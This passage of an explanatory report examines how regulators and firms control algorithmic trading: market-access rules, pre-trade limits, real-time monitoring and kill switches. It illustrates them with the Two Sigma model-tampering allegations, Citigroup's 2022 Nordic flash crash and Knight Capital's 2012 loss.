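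According to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), some brokers objected before the certificate was adopted that the review and certificate would be costly and would divert supervisors from other work. Others wanted a chief risk officer, a chief compliance officer or an outside firm to sign instead. A good argument for this is that a chief risk officer probably understands the controls better. The SEC insisted on the chief executive because it wanted the most senior manager to be responsible and expected the duty to make business and compliance staff talk to each other. A chief executive can also give the compliance staff money and overrule a trading desk, which an outside firm cannot do.

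The SEC expected the rule to cover about 1,375 brokers. It allowed them to combine the new certificate with other annual certifications in one document, as long as the document contained the substance of each. This saves paperwork but makes it easier to treat the certificate as routine.

Inspection findings suggest that some firms do treat it that way. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* page describes periodic testing of the controls as the basis for the chief executive's certificate. Yet FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) says that some firms failed to document the annual review, for example by keeping no inventory of the systems, controls and limits they had reviewed. The chief executive of such a firm would be certifying a review whose scope nobody could reconstruct. Other firms relied on outside vendors' controls without understanding how those controls worked. FINRA gives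 no count, so its findings do not show how common these failures are.

Incentives inside a firm can weaken testing and review. Each extra week of testing delays the income from a new strategy, while the losses that testing prevents are never seen. A reviewer who has approved fifty harmless updates has reason to expect another harmless one and may check it less carefully. The person who signs often relies on a summary from people who want the release to go ahead. Knight Capital's certificate, which the SEC found defective, did not prevent its 2012 loss.

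Regulators can make it harder for people to sign off without a proper review by asking for the evidence behind each approval. FINRA recommends that firms test whether a limit would stop an erroneous order, such as a very large one in a thinly traded share, and keep the information they used for each decision to change a limit or leave it alone. An examiner can repeat such a test and compare the result with the firm's records.

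### Two Sigma and the models that changed after approval

The case of Two Sigma, a large US hedge fund manager, is a harder test of what approval achieves, because the government alleges that an employee secretly altered models the firm was already using. Two Sigma trades for clients using computer models that forecast how securities will perform. According to the SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), Jian Wu, a model developer, created or helped to create at least fourteen of these models. The SEC alleges that between November 2021 and August 2023, Wu made unauthorized changes that caused the fourteen or more models in effect to copy the forecasts of other Two Sigma models, while telling the firm that their forecasts were unique.

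The copying mattered because a firm that combines many forecasts depends on their errors partly cancelling out. Suppose ten models have equal weight and independent errors of the same typical size, σ. The average of the ten then has a typical error of σ/√10, or about 0.32σ. If four of the models secretly copy a fifth, one forecast carries half the weight, and the typical error becomes

σ × √(0.5² + 5 × 0.1²) ≈ 0.55σ.

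The firm still sees ten models on its list, but its combined forecast is much less reliable, and far more of its money depends on a single prediction than anyone intended. The figures are invented, but the SEC alleges that Two Sigma similarly bought and sold securities in amounts, concentrations and frequencies that differed from its intended strategies.

Some clients lost at least $165 million, which Two Sigma later repaid. Wu allegedly gained through performance pay, which Stempel, reporting for Reuters, puts at $23.5 million. By September 2025, Wu was under indictment for fraud and money laundering and prosecutors described him as a fugitive, but no court had ruled on the charges.

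The SEC had already settled a case against Two Sigma itself in January 2025. It accused the firm's two advisory companies of failing to respond reasonably to vulnerabilities they knew about in their models. "Doing nothing for years is not the answer," said Sanjay Wadhwa, then the acting head of enforcement. The companies agreed to pay a combined $90 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings, Investment Executive reported.

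If the allegations are true, Two Sigma's managers had approved its models but did not know what the models would do, because the firm was trading on versions they had not authorized. An approval can give good grounds for trusting the version that someone tested, but not one changed later. The person best able to explain the models also had a financial reason to conceal the changes. When firms restrict who may look inside a strategy, as the firms Lange visited did, fewer colleagues can notice such changes.

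Reviewing each order would probably not have exposed the scheme either. A purchase based on a copied forecast looks like any other purchase, and the fault becomes visible only when someone compares many forecasts or positions. Change records of the kind that RTS 6 requires would help if the software automatically created one every time anyone altered a live model, but not if developers had to report their own changes. A firm can also regularly compare each live model's settings and forecasts with those of the approved version, and check whether supposedly independent models have started to agree.

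## Automatic checks before an order reaches the market

Pre-trade controls are automatic checks that an order must pass before it reaches the market. An algorithm can send a bad order even after passing every test, and a trader can mistype an order. The controls catch some of the errors that people on the trading floor used to notice.

When the SEC adopted the Market Access Rule in 2010, it described the sort of accident it wanted to prevent, in which a faulty algorithm sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If staff take two minutes to notice, the algorithm will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Software that caps the total at $1 million would refuse the 167th order, about a sixth of a second after the fault began.

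### Two orders and six checks

Article 15 of the EU's RTS 6 requires firms to check the price, value and volume of every order and the number of messages they send. They must also limit how often a strategy can repeat itself and set market and credit risk limits. The US rule is less specific. Brokers must reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital threshold, have an unreasonable price or size, or look like duplicates, but they can choose their own methods.

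Suppose an algorithm wants to buy q shares at price p. The reference price r is the last trade price, $20.00. The algorithm has already sent m = 40 messages this second and run its strategy n = 120 times. Earlier orders have used E = $900,000 of the client's credit. The limits in the table are invented.

| Check | Passes if | Limit | Order A: 400 shares at $20.05 | Order B: 40,000 shares at $20.05 |
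|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price collar | r(1 − c) ≤ p ≤ r(1 + c) | c = 5%, so $19 to $21 | $20.05, passes | $20.05, passes |
| Maximum value | p × q ≤ V | $100,000 | $8,020, passes | $802,000, stopped |
| Maximum volume | q ≤ Q | 5,000 shares | 400, passes | 40,000, stopped |
| Message limit | m + 1 ≤ M | 100 a second | 41, passes | 41, passes |
| Repeated execution | n + 1 ≤ N | 500 runs | 121, passes | 121, passes |
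| Credit or capital | E + p × q ≤ L | $1,000,000 | $908,020, passes | $1,702,000, stopped |

Order B is the same as order A, but with two extra zeros mistakenly added to the quantity. Its price is reasonable, so it passes the price collar, but the limit on order value blocks it.

A firm needs a price collar as well as size limits. The SEC gives the example of a trader who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but enters 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000 and the mistaken one has fewer shares, so only a check on price can catch it.

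The limit on repeated execution switches off the strategy instead of rejecting a single order. In the example, the system would stop after 500 runs until a designated member of staff turned it back on, so a person would make one decision for every 500 runs.

The credit check has to count orders when the firm sends them, because many waiting orders can turn into trades before anyone recalculates the firm's exposure. One commenter on the draft US rule wanted to count only completed trades. The SEC refused, but it let brokers count waiting orders in proportion to the likelihood that they will trade, provided they keep checking the estimate. If a market maker has $5 million of waiting orders and its model predicts that 4 percent will trade, they count as $200,000. The estimate is probably least reliable in a crash, when a market maker's bids may all trade at once. In 2012 Knight Capital had no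 automatic check that linked its orders to its capital limit.

### Who controls the limits

The algorithm often belongs to a broker's client. A hedge fund that is not a member of an exchange can send its orders under a broker's identification code. Before the Market Access Rule, some brokers let these orders go straight to the exchange without checks, a practice known as naked access. Others relied on the client's assurance that it had its own controls. The rule ended this by requiring the broker to have direct and exclusive control of the financial limits, so only the broker's staff can raise a client's limit during the day.

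The broker is responsible for every trade under its code and bears the immediate financial risk. The SEC wrote that a client in charge of its own limits would be "policing itself". The client would also be most tempted to raise a limit just as a losing strategy was about to reach it. A broker may assign some regulatory checks by written contract to another registered broker that knows the final customer better, but it keeps overall responsibility.

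Some commenters wanted exchanges to run the checks, so that every order on a market would face the same ones. But an exchange receives only part of a client's orders and cannot tell how much credit the client has used elsewhere. Under the SEC's rule, brokers can use an exchange's checks as part of their own system. A broker that gives a client a $1 million limit across five exchanges could set $200,000 at each, but it could not move unused credit from one exchange to another. The arrangement is simple, but a client that trades on only one exchange can use just a fifth of its credit.

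RTS 6 applies the same principle. A client's orders must pass through the controls of the firm that gives it access, even if the client has already checked them, and only that firm may change the settings. But FINRA reports cases of brokers giving up this control by letting an exchange or another trading venue set the financial thresholds for their orders.

ESMA wants a firm's traders, risk managers and compliance staff to set the limits together, with support from IT. Traders know what a normal order looks like in their market, but they have the most to gain from a loose limit.

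### Hard blocks and soft blocks

ESMA's 2026 briefing distinguishes between hard and soft blocks. A hard block stops an order, and the trader cannot override it. A soft block warns the trader, who can then send the order anyway. EU firms must have hard blocks, and ESMA strongly recommends adding soft blocks at lower thresholds. For example, a system with a soft limit of $50,000 and a hard limit of $100,000 gives a warning for a $70,000 order and blocks a $120,000 order.

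A limit is a hard block only if the trading desk cannot lift it. Traders must also be unable to get around it by splitting an order, for example by sending a $120,000 order as three orders of $40,000.

RTS 6 allows a firm to release a blocked order for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, if the risk management function verifies the order and a designated person authorizes it. People review each of these orders individually, which is feasible because the software blocks only a few.

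ESMA recommends requiring traders to take some action, such as re-entering the order's details, before they can proceed past a soft block. FINRA commends firms that make staff record why they released an order and have a supervisor review the reasons.

### Limits on parent and child orders

Limits on single orders rarely stop an execution algorithm, because it trades in small pieces. Suppose a client wants to buy 10,000 shares and the algorithm sends child orders for 200 shares each. It should stop after 50 of them have traded. If a fault prevents it from registering its trades, it will keep sending child orders, and each will pass a limit of 5,000 shares. After an hour at one order a second, the client could own 720,000 shares.

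ESMA therefore expects firms to apply value or volume limits to the parent order as well as to each child order, and to check the running total of the child orders against the parent. One way to write this check is

shares already bought + shares in open child orders + shares in the new child order ≤ shares in the parent order.

After 50 trades the left side would be 10,000 + 0 + 200, and the software would refuse the next order. The total must exclude cancelled orders, or the check would stop many sound orders long before they were complete. The number of shares bought should come from the exchange's confirmations, because the fault may be in the algorithm's own records.

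In May 2021, a fault at Citigroup Global Markets, Citigroup's London-based broker, caused its software to send an exchange about 600 orders a second in one share, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024). The Authority is the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and the largest investment firms. The exchange noticed the orders first. By the time Citigroup's staff cancelled the parent order, the software had generated 1,066,493 child orders.

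Citigroup had a check for duplicate child orders, but in January 2021 it asked its technology staff to switch off a redundant check on parent orders, and a bug switched off the child-order check too. Staff who monitored the algorithm received no alert, because the disabled check was supposed to send it. Pre-trade controls are software too, so firms need to test them after every change.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

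A running total does not help when the parent order itself is wrong. On May 2, 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at the same Citigroup firm wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge part of a client's trade. The trader typed 58 million into the order screen's field for the number of units of a share index instead of the field for the value of the basket. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created orders to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 stocks, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024).

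The trader checked the size of the basket in only one place, a field that normally showed the number of units multiplied by the index price. The price feed was unavailable that morning, so the price defaulted to −1 and the field showed −58,000,000. The trader had expected to see 58 million and clicked "Execute". Other fields on the same screen showed the correct value.

A box then opened with 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The PRA counted 65 from hard blocks and the rest from soft blocks. The most useful warning, from a soft block on baskets worth more than $100 million, was at the bottom of the list and gave no amount because of the missing price. The trader could cancel everything or override all the soft warnings at once, and chose to override them without scrolling down. A last box showed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion,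 and the trader clicked "OK".

| What happened | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader entered the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped orders in the order system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Algorithmic trading system rejected orders on arrival | 7 | $7 billion |
| Controls suspended orders that had begun to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| Orders stayed open until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |
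| Citigroup sold shares | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The orders went to a VWAP algorithm, which was due to spread them over the rest of the day. Only a small part of each order was in the market at any moment, which limited the damage. At 9:07 the trader looked at a separate risk system and saw a short position of $800 million that was growing quickly. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the orders at 9:10:30, about 14 minutes after the selling began. The staff assigned to monitor the firm's trading had not raised the alarm.

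An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4 percent within five minutes of the first sales. This became known as the Nordic flash crash, although the orders traded in 13 countries from Portugal to Finland. The regulators say the fall coincided with the sales but do not estimate how much of it the sales caused. Citigroup lost $48 million. In May 2024 the FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30 percent discount for settling.

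A hard block on the total value of a basket would have prevented all of this. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion in May 2022, but the firm had never extended it to London. London's hard blocks applied to each stock separately and allowed up to $2 billion or 200 million shares. Another hard block, at 95 percent of a stock's average daily volume, covered only orders that bypassed the algorithms. The FCA found that this block would also have stopped the whole basket if it had applied.

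Within two weeks, London had adopted the $4 billion limit and the volume limit and had cut the maximum for each stock to $250 million. The new basket limit is still about 70 times what the trader meant to sell, so a smaller error of the same kind could pass it, and another check would have to catch it.

### What the trader's three clicks were worth

The trader approved the order three times, by clicking "Execute", overriding the warnings and clicking "OK". The trader had time to read the list of warnings, because the algorithm had the whole day to sell and a delay of a few minutes would have mattered little.

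Habit is a more likely explanation. In November 2020 a trader on the same desk had closed the same type of warning box and sent orders with the wrong price limits, at a minor cost to the firm. That trader said the box often appeared because of problems with market data and price limits. A firm cannot notice such a habit unless it reviews the overrides, and Citigroup's internal auditors reported that year that nobody monitored whether traders had good reasons for overriding soft blocks.

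The last box did show the right figure, and a person eventually found the mistake, which both count in favor of human confirmation. But the trader found it in a separate system, where the position was plainly not what the trader expected. The earlier check had failed because the field repeated the trader's own number. Confirmation would work better if the trader had to enter something that software could compare with the order. If the last box had required the intended value in dollars, the trader would presumably have typed 58 million, and the software could have refused an order thousands of times larger.

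The case is strong evidence against relying on soft blocks to stop errors that could move a whole market. It does not show that soft blocks are useless, because the notices do not include the number of mistakes that warnings stopped on other days.

### Tight limits and loose limits

The Nordic crash led ESMA and national supervisors to examine firms' pre-trade controls in 2024. They found that most firms had them, but practices differed and were not always robust. ESMA now expects firms to justify their limits with quantitative data and to record how often each one stops an order.

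Tighter limits catch more errors but also stop more good orders, which can leave a client with half a trade or a bank with an unhedged risk. A tight message limit may prevent a market maker from cancelling stale quotes. Staff also have to review false alarms. If a firm sends a million orders a day and its checks wrongly stop one in 10,000, that makes 100 harmless orders to review every day. If only one order a month is actually wrong, staff will see about 2,000 false alarms for each real one, and will be inclined to release the real one too.

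One limit for all shares makes both problems worse. An order for 100,000 shares is trivial in a stock that trades 50 million a day, but exceeds a whole day's trading in one that trades 80,000. Firms can instead compare the order with the average daily volume (ADV):

q ≤ a × ADV

With a = 5 percent, the limit would be 2.5 million shares in the busy stock and 4,000 in the quiet one.

Suitable limits also change with the market. One of Citigroup's controls suspended an order if the share price had moved too far since the order arrived. The firm widened the permitted move from 5 to 15 percent in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and did not review the setting again until after the crash in May 2022. The control suspended only eight of the mistaken orders, and the FCA concluded that it would have suspended more at the old setting. If the wider limit had expired automatically,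 someone would have had to reconsider it. FINRA recommends that firms check that credit limits return to their original values after temporary increases.

Firms also have to control who changes these limits. Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup's equity derivatives traders changed the maximum value in their quoting system about 985 times without the approval that the firm's own policy required. The PRA found that the traders did not know they needed approval. Only 31 of the changes raised the maximum, but the firm had no assurance that those increases were sensible.

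Many checks depend on a reference price, and firms must decide what happens when it is missing. FINRA recommends having a substitute ready, such as the previous day's closing price. If there is no substitute either, the software can block the order or let it continue with a warning, as Citigroup's did. Blocking is safer for the market, but a broken data feed would then stop the firm's trading.

### Orders that pass every check

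Pre-trade controls work best when individual orders are abnormal or there are abnormally many of them. A faulty algorithm might repeatedly buy 100 shares at the offer and sell them at the bid, five cents lower, losing $5 on each round trip. The price and size of each order would be normal, and the algorithm would use little credit because each sale would close the position opened by the last purchase. At 1,000 round trips a minute, it would lose $300,000 an hour. A limit on repeated execution could stop it, but only if the firm had set the limit low enough. A limit on accumulated losses would be more direct.

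Manipulation can also consist of orders that look ordinary. A trader may place several bids to suggest demand, sell at the higher price that results, and then cancel the bids. Each bid would be legitimate if the trader meant to buy. The SEC therefore treats checking for manipulation as a post-trade task, and the Market Access Rule does not require brokers to do it immediately.

Each firm's limits apply only to orders that pass through that firm. If fifty firms each sell $10 million of the same share, $500 million of selling reaches the market even though every firm has stayed within its limits. Only controls at the exchange, such as price bands, apply to all of those orders together.

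## Real-time monitoring and kill switches

An algorithm can lose money steadily even if every order it sends passes its pre-trade controls. A person watching its profits would see the losses mount, so firms monitor their trading as it happens. If something looks wrong, staff can use a kill switch, which immediately cancels the firm's open orders and can stop it from sending more.

### What the screens show

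Monitoring staff typically watch each algorithm's position, its profit or loss, its message rate and the orders that exchanges reject. Software raises an alert when one of these leaves its expected range. A market maker's position should keep returning to around zero, so a position that only grows suggests the algorithm is trading in one direction. A sudden rise in messages may mean the software is stuck in a loop. A steady loss is harder to interpret, because a sound algorithm also loses money on a bad day. ESMA wants repeated soft-block warnings to reach monitoring staff as well, so that someone besides the trader who clicks through them sees them.

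If an algorithm fails to record its own trades, a screen that relies on its records will show no position while the firm keeps buying. The European Commission's RTS 6 therefore requires firms to compare their logs with those of exchanges and brokers, in real time where the data arrive in real time. Many exchanges supply a "drop copy", a separate, nearly immediate report of all a firm's trades. A mismatch between the drop copy and the firm's own records can be an early warning, according to *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), a guide from FIA, the futures industry's trade association.

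Staff also need to see the important alerts first. In May 2018 a client asked Citigroup's London broker to buy and sell the same 3,516,027 shares at the closing price, to move a holding from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its €20 million limit. Citigroup's monitoring system did not rank alerts by size or link related orders, and staff noticed only the rejected purchase. They quickly split it in two and got an order for 2 million shares into the closing auction, with no matching sale. The price jumped and fell back the next morning, which cost the firm $2.7 million, the PRA found.

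### Who watches, and how soon they must know

RTS 6 requires two parties to monitor algorithmic trading whenever the firm is sending orders, including orders from clients who trade under its code. One is the trader in charge of the algorithm, who knows how it should behave but has reasons to keep it running. The other is the risk management function or a separate risk control team, which must not report to the trader and must be able to challenge the trader's decisions. A firm may hire an outside company for this role. According to ESMA, the head of a trading desk is not independent of the desk's traders, and an IT department lacks the powers to challenge them.

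Supervisors and exchanges must be able to reach the monitoring staff at all times, and the firm must periodically test its contact procedures, including those for use outside trading hours. Someone outside the firm may well notice a fault first, as the exchange did in 2021 when Citigroup's software sent it 600 orders a second.

Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event. The same limit applies to exchanges. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) states that, to be effective, an exchange's alerts must come as close to instantly as technology allows, "and therefore within no more than five seconds". It does not explain why the maximum is five seconds and not one. If a faulty algorithm sent $6 million of orders a second, as in the SEC's example, $30 million of orders could go out before the alert was due.

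The five-second limit also applies only to the alert. After the alert, RTS 6 requires staff to respond "in a timely manner" and the firm to take remedial action as soon as possible.

### How delay becomes harm

A rough formula for the damage from a fault is

harm ≈ r × (t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + t₄)

where r is the harm done per second and the four times are those needed to detect the fault, diagnose it, decide what to do and act.

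Citigroup's mistaken basket order in May 2022 shows how the delays add up. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares in 830 seconds, or about $1.7 million a second. The trader noticed nothing for more than ten minutes, and diagnosing the problem, deciding what to do and acting took about another three and a half minutes.

Within six seconds, the software had generated 284 alerts, each for an order above $25 million. But the desk that normally watched for them was on scheduled leave and had handed over its duties eight minutes before the selling began. The team that took over usually monitored orders from outside clients. According to the FCA, as prices fell, its staff telephoned trading desks, checked the newswires and answered clients' questions, but did not connect the drop to their own firm. A second monitoring team's system had filtered out all but eight of the alerts. That team emailed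 the first team at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

If someone had acted on the first alerts and then needed the same three and a half minutes, the firm would have sold about $360 million of shares at its average pace, roughly a quarter of the actual total. This estimate is rough because automatic controls were suspending orders throughout and the selling may have been fastest at the start.

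| Stage | What software can shorten | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Measures activity constantly and raises alerts | Notice the alert and take it seriously |
| Diagnose | Ranks alerts and traces orders to an algorithm | Judge whether the trading is a fault or intended |
| Decide | Stops trading when it reaches a preset limit | Choose the limits, and judge cases they do not cover |
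| Act | Cancels thousands of orders with one command | Telephone brokers and exchanges, and deal with positions |

Automation has helped most with detection and action. Diagnosis is harder to speed up because it depends on knowing what someone meant to do. During Knight Capital's 45-minute trading failure in 2012, staff were still looking for the cause while the losses grew. At Citigroup, the software could detect that the orders were large, but only the trader knew that they should have totaled $58 million.

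### A kill switch, level by level

Suppose a market maker has 10,000 open orders on three exchanges, some sent directly and some through a broker, and one of its strategies goes wrong.

The trader or a risk manager can disable a single algorithm. The software should block the algorithm's new orders before cancelling its old ones, or the algorithm may send a replacement for each cancelled order. Staff can leave the firm's other algorithms running because RTS 6 requires every order to be traceable to the algorithm and to the trader, desk or client responsible for it. The switch may also be separate from the trading application, which helps if that application has frozen.

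If a firm's staff cannot tell which strategy is at fault, they can cancel all its orders. RTS 6 requires a firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, on every venue it uses. But the firm's own message limit can delay this, because the limits in RTS 6 count cancellations as well as new orders. At 100 messages a second, cancelling 10,000 orders one by one would take 100 seconds. FIA says a message limit should never reject a cancellation. An exchange tool that cancels all the orders from one connection avoids this delay.

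A broker can cut off a client through its own pre-trade controls or a tool provided by the exchange. The client should not be able to reverse the cutoff. The broker's switch stops only orders that pass through that broker, so orders the market maker sends directly to the exchange would remain.

An EU exchange must be able to suspend a member on its own initiative or at the request of the member or the supervisor. It must also be able to cancel a member's orders after a suspension, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or when the member asks because it cannot delete them itself for technical reasons. Each exchange can suspend members and cancel orders only in its own market, so someone has to contact the other two exchanges.

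Some orders will trade before their cancellations reach the exchange. Staff therefore can't know what the firm owns until they receive the exchanges' confirmations and check them against the firm's records.

If a firm loses its connection, it cannot send cancellations, so many exchanges offer "cancel on disconnect". When the exchange detects a network error or stops receiving the regular signals that show a connection is alive, it tries to cancel every open order from that connection. Orders from the firm's other connections stay in the market. Cancellation is not guaranteed, and FIA wants the service to remain optional because cancelling can add risk. For example, a trader trying to sell 50,000 shares could be left holding them because a brief network failure caused the order to be cancelled.

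Cancel on disconnect often does not protect a broker's clients. If a client loses its connection to the broker, the broker's link to the exchange still works, so the exchange does not cancel the client's orders. The client usually has to ask the broker to cancel them manually. Cancel on disconnect also does not stop a faulty algorithm that stays connected.

### What it leaves undone

A kill switch cancels orders that have not traded. Executed trades stand unless an exchange later agrees to adjust or cancel them under its rules on errors. Even with a perfect kill switch, Citigroup would still have had to buy back most of the shares it had sold by mistake.

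A kill switch can also leave a sound trade half finished. Suppose a firm buys $20 million of shares and hedges them by selling index futures, so that a fall in the market costs it little. If the switch stops trading after the firm has sold only $12 million of futures, the other $8 million of shares is unhedged, and a 2 percent fall costs the firm $160,000.

Some kill switches therefore still allow orders that reduce risk. This works only if the software records the firm's position correctly. If a fault makes it record that the firm owns 10,000 shares when the firm has sold 10,000 that it did not own, the software will allow further sales as "risk-reducing" and make the position worse. An independent record such as the drop copy matters most in this situation.

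RTS 6 requires firms to have backup ways to manage outstanding orders and positions, and to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading. An orderly shutdown is hardest for a large market maker, because other traders rely on its quotes and a sudden withdrawal can itself move prices.

### Who may press it, and why they might wait

FIA recommends that exchanges require brokers and trading firms to register the staff who may use an exchange's kill switch, and that the system warn those staff of the consequences. It describes the switch as a last resort, for when other actions have failed or are not feasible. It also suggests that the switch may become redundant if firms, brokers and exchanges all have adequate pre-trade controls. A fault at Citigroup in 2021 is a good argument against this, because one bug disabled both a pre-trade check and the alert that depended on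 it.

Staff have understandable reasons to hesitate. The cost of stopping is immediate and easy to trace to the person who pressed the button, while nobody can be sure what the fault would have cost. Let p be the chance that the fault is real, r the loss per minute, t the minutes needed to make sure, and C the cost of a needless stop. Stopping at once is then the better choice if

p × r × t > (1 − p) × C.

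Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a real fault, checking takes five minutes, and a needless stop costs $200,000. The expected cost of stopping immediately is $160,000, because there is an 80 percent chance that the stop is needless. If the fault would lose $100,000 a minute, the expected loss from waiting is $100,000, so it is reasonable to check first. At $1 million a minute, the expected loss from waiting is $1 million, and stopping immediately would be worthwhile even if the chance of a fault were only about 4 percent.

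Few people could do this calculation during an emergency, and they would rarely know r, so it is easier to settle the criteria beforehand. The PRA (2018) expects firms that trade algorithmically to have a written procedure that sets out the considerations for stopping and restarting, who can authorise a restart, and what happens to outstanding orders. Risk managers must be able to restrict trading as well as object to it. Where a firm uses a vendor's algorithm, ESMA wants the contract to let the firm suspend trading without the vendor's consent.

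Firms can also let software stop trading without human approval. The PRA expects them to have both manual and automatic controls that stop trading, and to require a person to restart it. With an automatic stop, diagnosis and most of the decision-making happen after trading has ended, so they don't prolong it. At Citigroup, automatic controls suspended most of the mistaken orders without anyone first diagnosing the mistake.

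The objection to automatic stops is that false alarms cost money. A firm that runs 100 strategies for 250 days a year has 25,000 strategy-days. If its trigger goes off wrongly on one in every 1,000 of them, and each stop costs $20,000, the firm loses $500,000 a year. The trigger is still worth having if it also ends one real fault ten minutes sooner, when that fault is losing $100,000 a minute, because this saves $1 million. A trigger ten times as sensitive to harmless events would cost $5 million and would not be worth having. False alarms also tend to cluster in volatile markets, when a market maker's absence does the most damage. Firms then widen their limits and may forget to narrow them again, as Citigroup did after March 2020.

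A false alarm costs less if a firm can respond in steps. ESMA describes actions that can start with one algorithm in one instrument, or for one client, and go as far as withdrawing from the market or using the kill switch. A firm can automate the small steps, which are easy to reverse, and leave the largest ones to a person. But if a fault spreads quickly across strategies, waiting for that person may cost more than a full automatic stop.

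### How firms test and staff these functions

There is much more public evidence on what firms should do than on how fast they can do it. The FCA's *Algorithmic Trading Compliance in Wholesale Markets* (2018) treats an effective kill function as something to test during development. It commends firms whose inventory of algorithms lists every risk control for each one, including the kill function. Compliance staff must also be in contact with the people who can use the kill function.

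The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money, using their self-assessments and validation reports, among other evidence. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, and most kept complete inventories of their algorithms. But some inventories did not name the people approved to operate an algorithm, and sometimes nobody had clearly defined who was responsible for pre-trade and post-trade controls. In an emergency, staff at such a firm could lose time finding out whom to call. Some compliance staff understood the controls poorly, and at some firms a few people handled a large volume of alerts about possible market abuse.

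The FCA required formal attestations from two of the ten firms in the review to make sure they made progress, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request. The review reports no specific finding on kill switches or real-time monitoring, so it does not show how long any of the firms would take to stop a faulty algorithm.

The PRA expects firms to test their kill switches periodically, including how quickly the procedure takes effect. A test that begins when someone presses the button leaves out any delay before that, which was most of the delay at Citigroup in 2022. A more realistic drill would begin with an unannounced alert on a day when the usual monitoring desk was away, and measure the time from the alert to the last cancellation.

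## Knight Capital's 45 minutes in 2012

On August 1, 2012, software at Knight Capital, a US broker and market maker, turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. The firm lost over $460 million and was no longer an independent company within a year. Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares at the time. It had automatic checks on incoming orders, position limits for some of its trading groups, and senior staff who watched its positions.

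The most detailed public account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

### Old code on one of eight servers

The fault was in SMARS, the router that took parent orders from the rest of Knight's system and sent child orders to exchanges and other venues. Knight was updating it for the Retail Liquidity Program, a new NYSE scheme for small investors' orders that was due to start on August 1.

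SMARS still contained the code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A yes-or-no marker on an order, called a flag, had once activated it. Knight reused this flag for the new program and intended to delete the Power Peg code at the same time. An order flagged "yes" would go to the new program on a server with the new code, but would start Power Peg on any server that still had the old code.

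By then Power Peg no longer worked properly. It originally counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped sending child orders once the parent was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's sequence, to use it in another application, and did not retest Power Peg. Without a working count, Power Peg would keep sending child orders until someone stopped it. Another part of Knight's system registered that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this information to SMARS.

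Knight installed the new code in stages, a few servers at a time, starting July 27. A technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second technician to check the installation, and it had no written procedures for installing code on this router, although other groups in the firm had such procedures. The staged installation probably could not have exposed the mistake, because the missed server would behave normally until it received orders with the reused flag.

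### From the first email to the stop

| Time on August 1 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:01 | A Knight system starts emailing staff about an error in SMARS, "Power Peg disabled" |
| 9:30 | The market opens, after 97 of these emails; seven servers process the new orders correctly and the eighth starts Power Peg |
| Around the open | Senior staff see a large position building up in one account |
| Between 9:30 and about 10:15 | Technology staff search for the cause and remove the new code from the seven correct servers |
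| About 10:15 | Knight stops sending the orders |

The emails concerned a separate group of orders, which customers had sent for trading before the open. About one email a minute arrived, on average, for an hour and a half. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and the staff who received them generally did not read them. The emails named a function that Knight had retired nine years earlier, which some recipients may not have recognized. Nobody used them to diagnose the problem after the open.

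Removing the new code from those seven servers made the problem worse. Engineers commonly go back to the last version that worked when a new release seems to cause trouble, but Knight's new code was correct, and the earlier version contained Power Peg. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so they now activated Power Peg on the seven servers as well. If Knight spread its orders evenly, the share of new flagged orders that reached the faulty code rose from one in eight to all.

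The SEC does not give the time of this step, or explain how Knight finally stopped the router.

### What the people watching could see

Knight's system put trades that it could not match to the unfilled part of a customer's order into a holding account called the 33 Account. Most of the unwanted position from the excess trades therefore built up in that account, where senior staff saw it as the market opened.

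They saw it on PMON, the firm's main tool for monitoring risk. PMON showed positions only after trades had taken place and could not block further orders. The 33 Account had a $2 million limit on its gross position, which is the value of everything held long plus everything sold short. PMON did not display that limit, so anyone looking at the screen had to know it already. PMON also sent no alerts about the firm's exposure, and it fell behind and gave inaccurate figures when volume was high, as it was that morning.

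Staff could see that the account was growing much too fast, but it also held positions from several other sources, so they could not quickly tell which system was responsible. Knight had no procedure for significant incidents and no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. It relied mainly on its technology staff, who tried to find and fix the fault while the router was still trading.

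Disconnecting SMARS would have held up orders from customers whose trades were going through properly. The router alone handled 1 percent or more of all trading in US-listed shares, and the new program had just begun.

Other automatic controls did not catch the orders. Knight limited the prices of a parent order and its child orders to within 9.5 percent of the best market price at the time SMARS received the parent. The limit did not apply to orders that arrived before the open for the opening auction, including the 212 that caused the trouble. Even where it applied, it would have allowed any number of repeated orders near the market price.

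### How fast the loss grew

Forty-five minutes is 2,700 seconds. On average, the router made

4,000,000 executions ÷ 2,700 seconds ≈ 1,480 executions per second.

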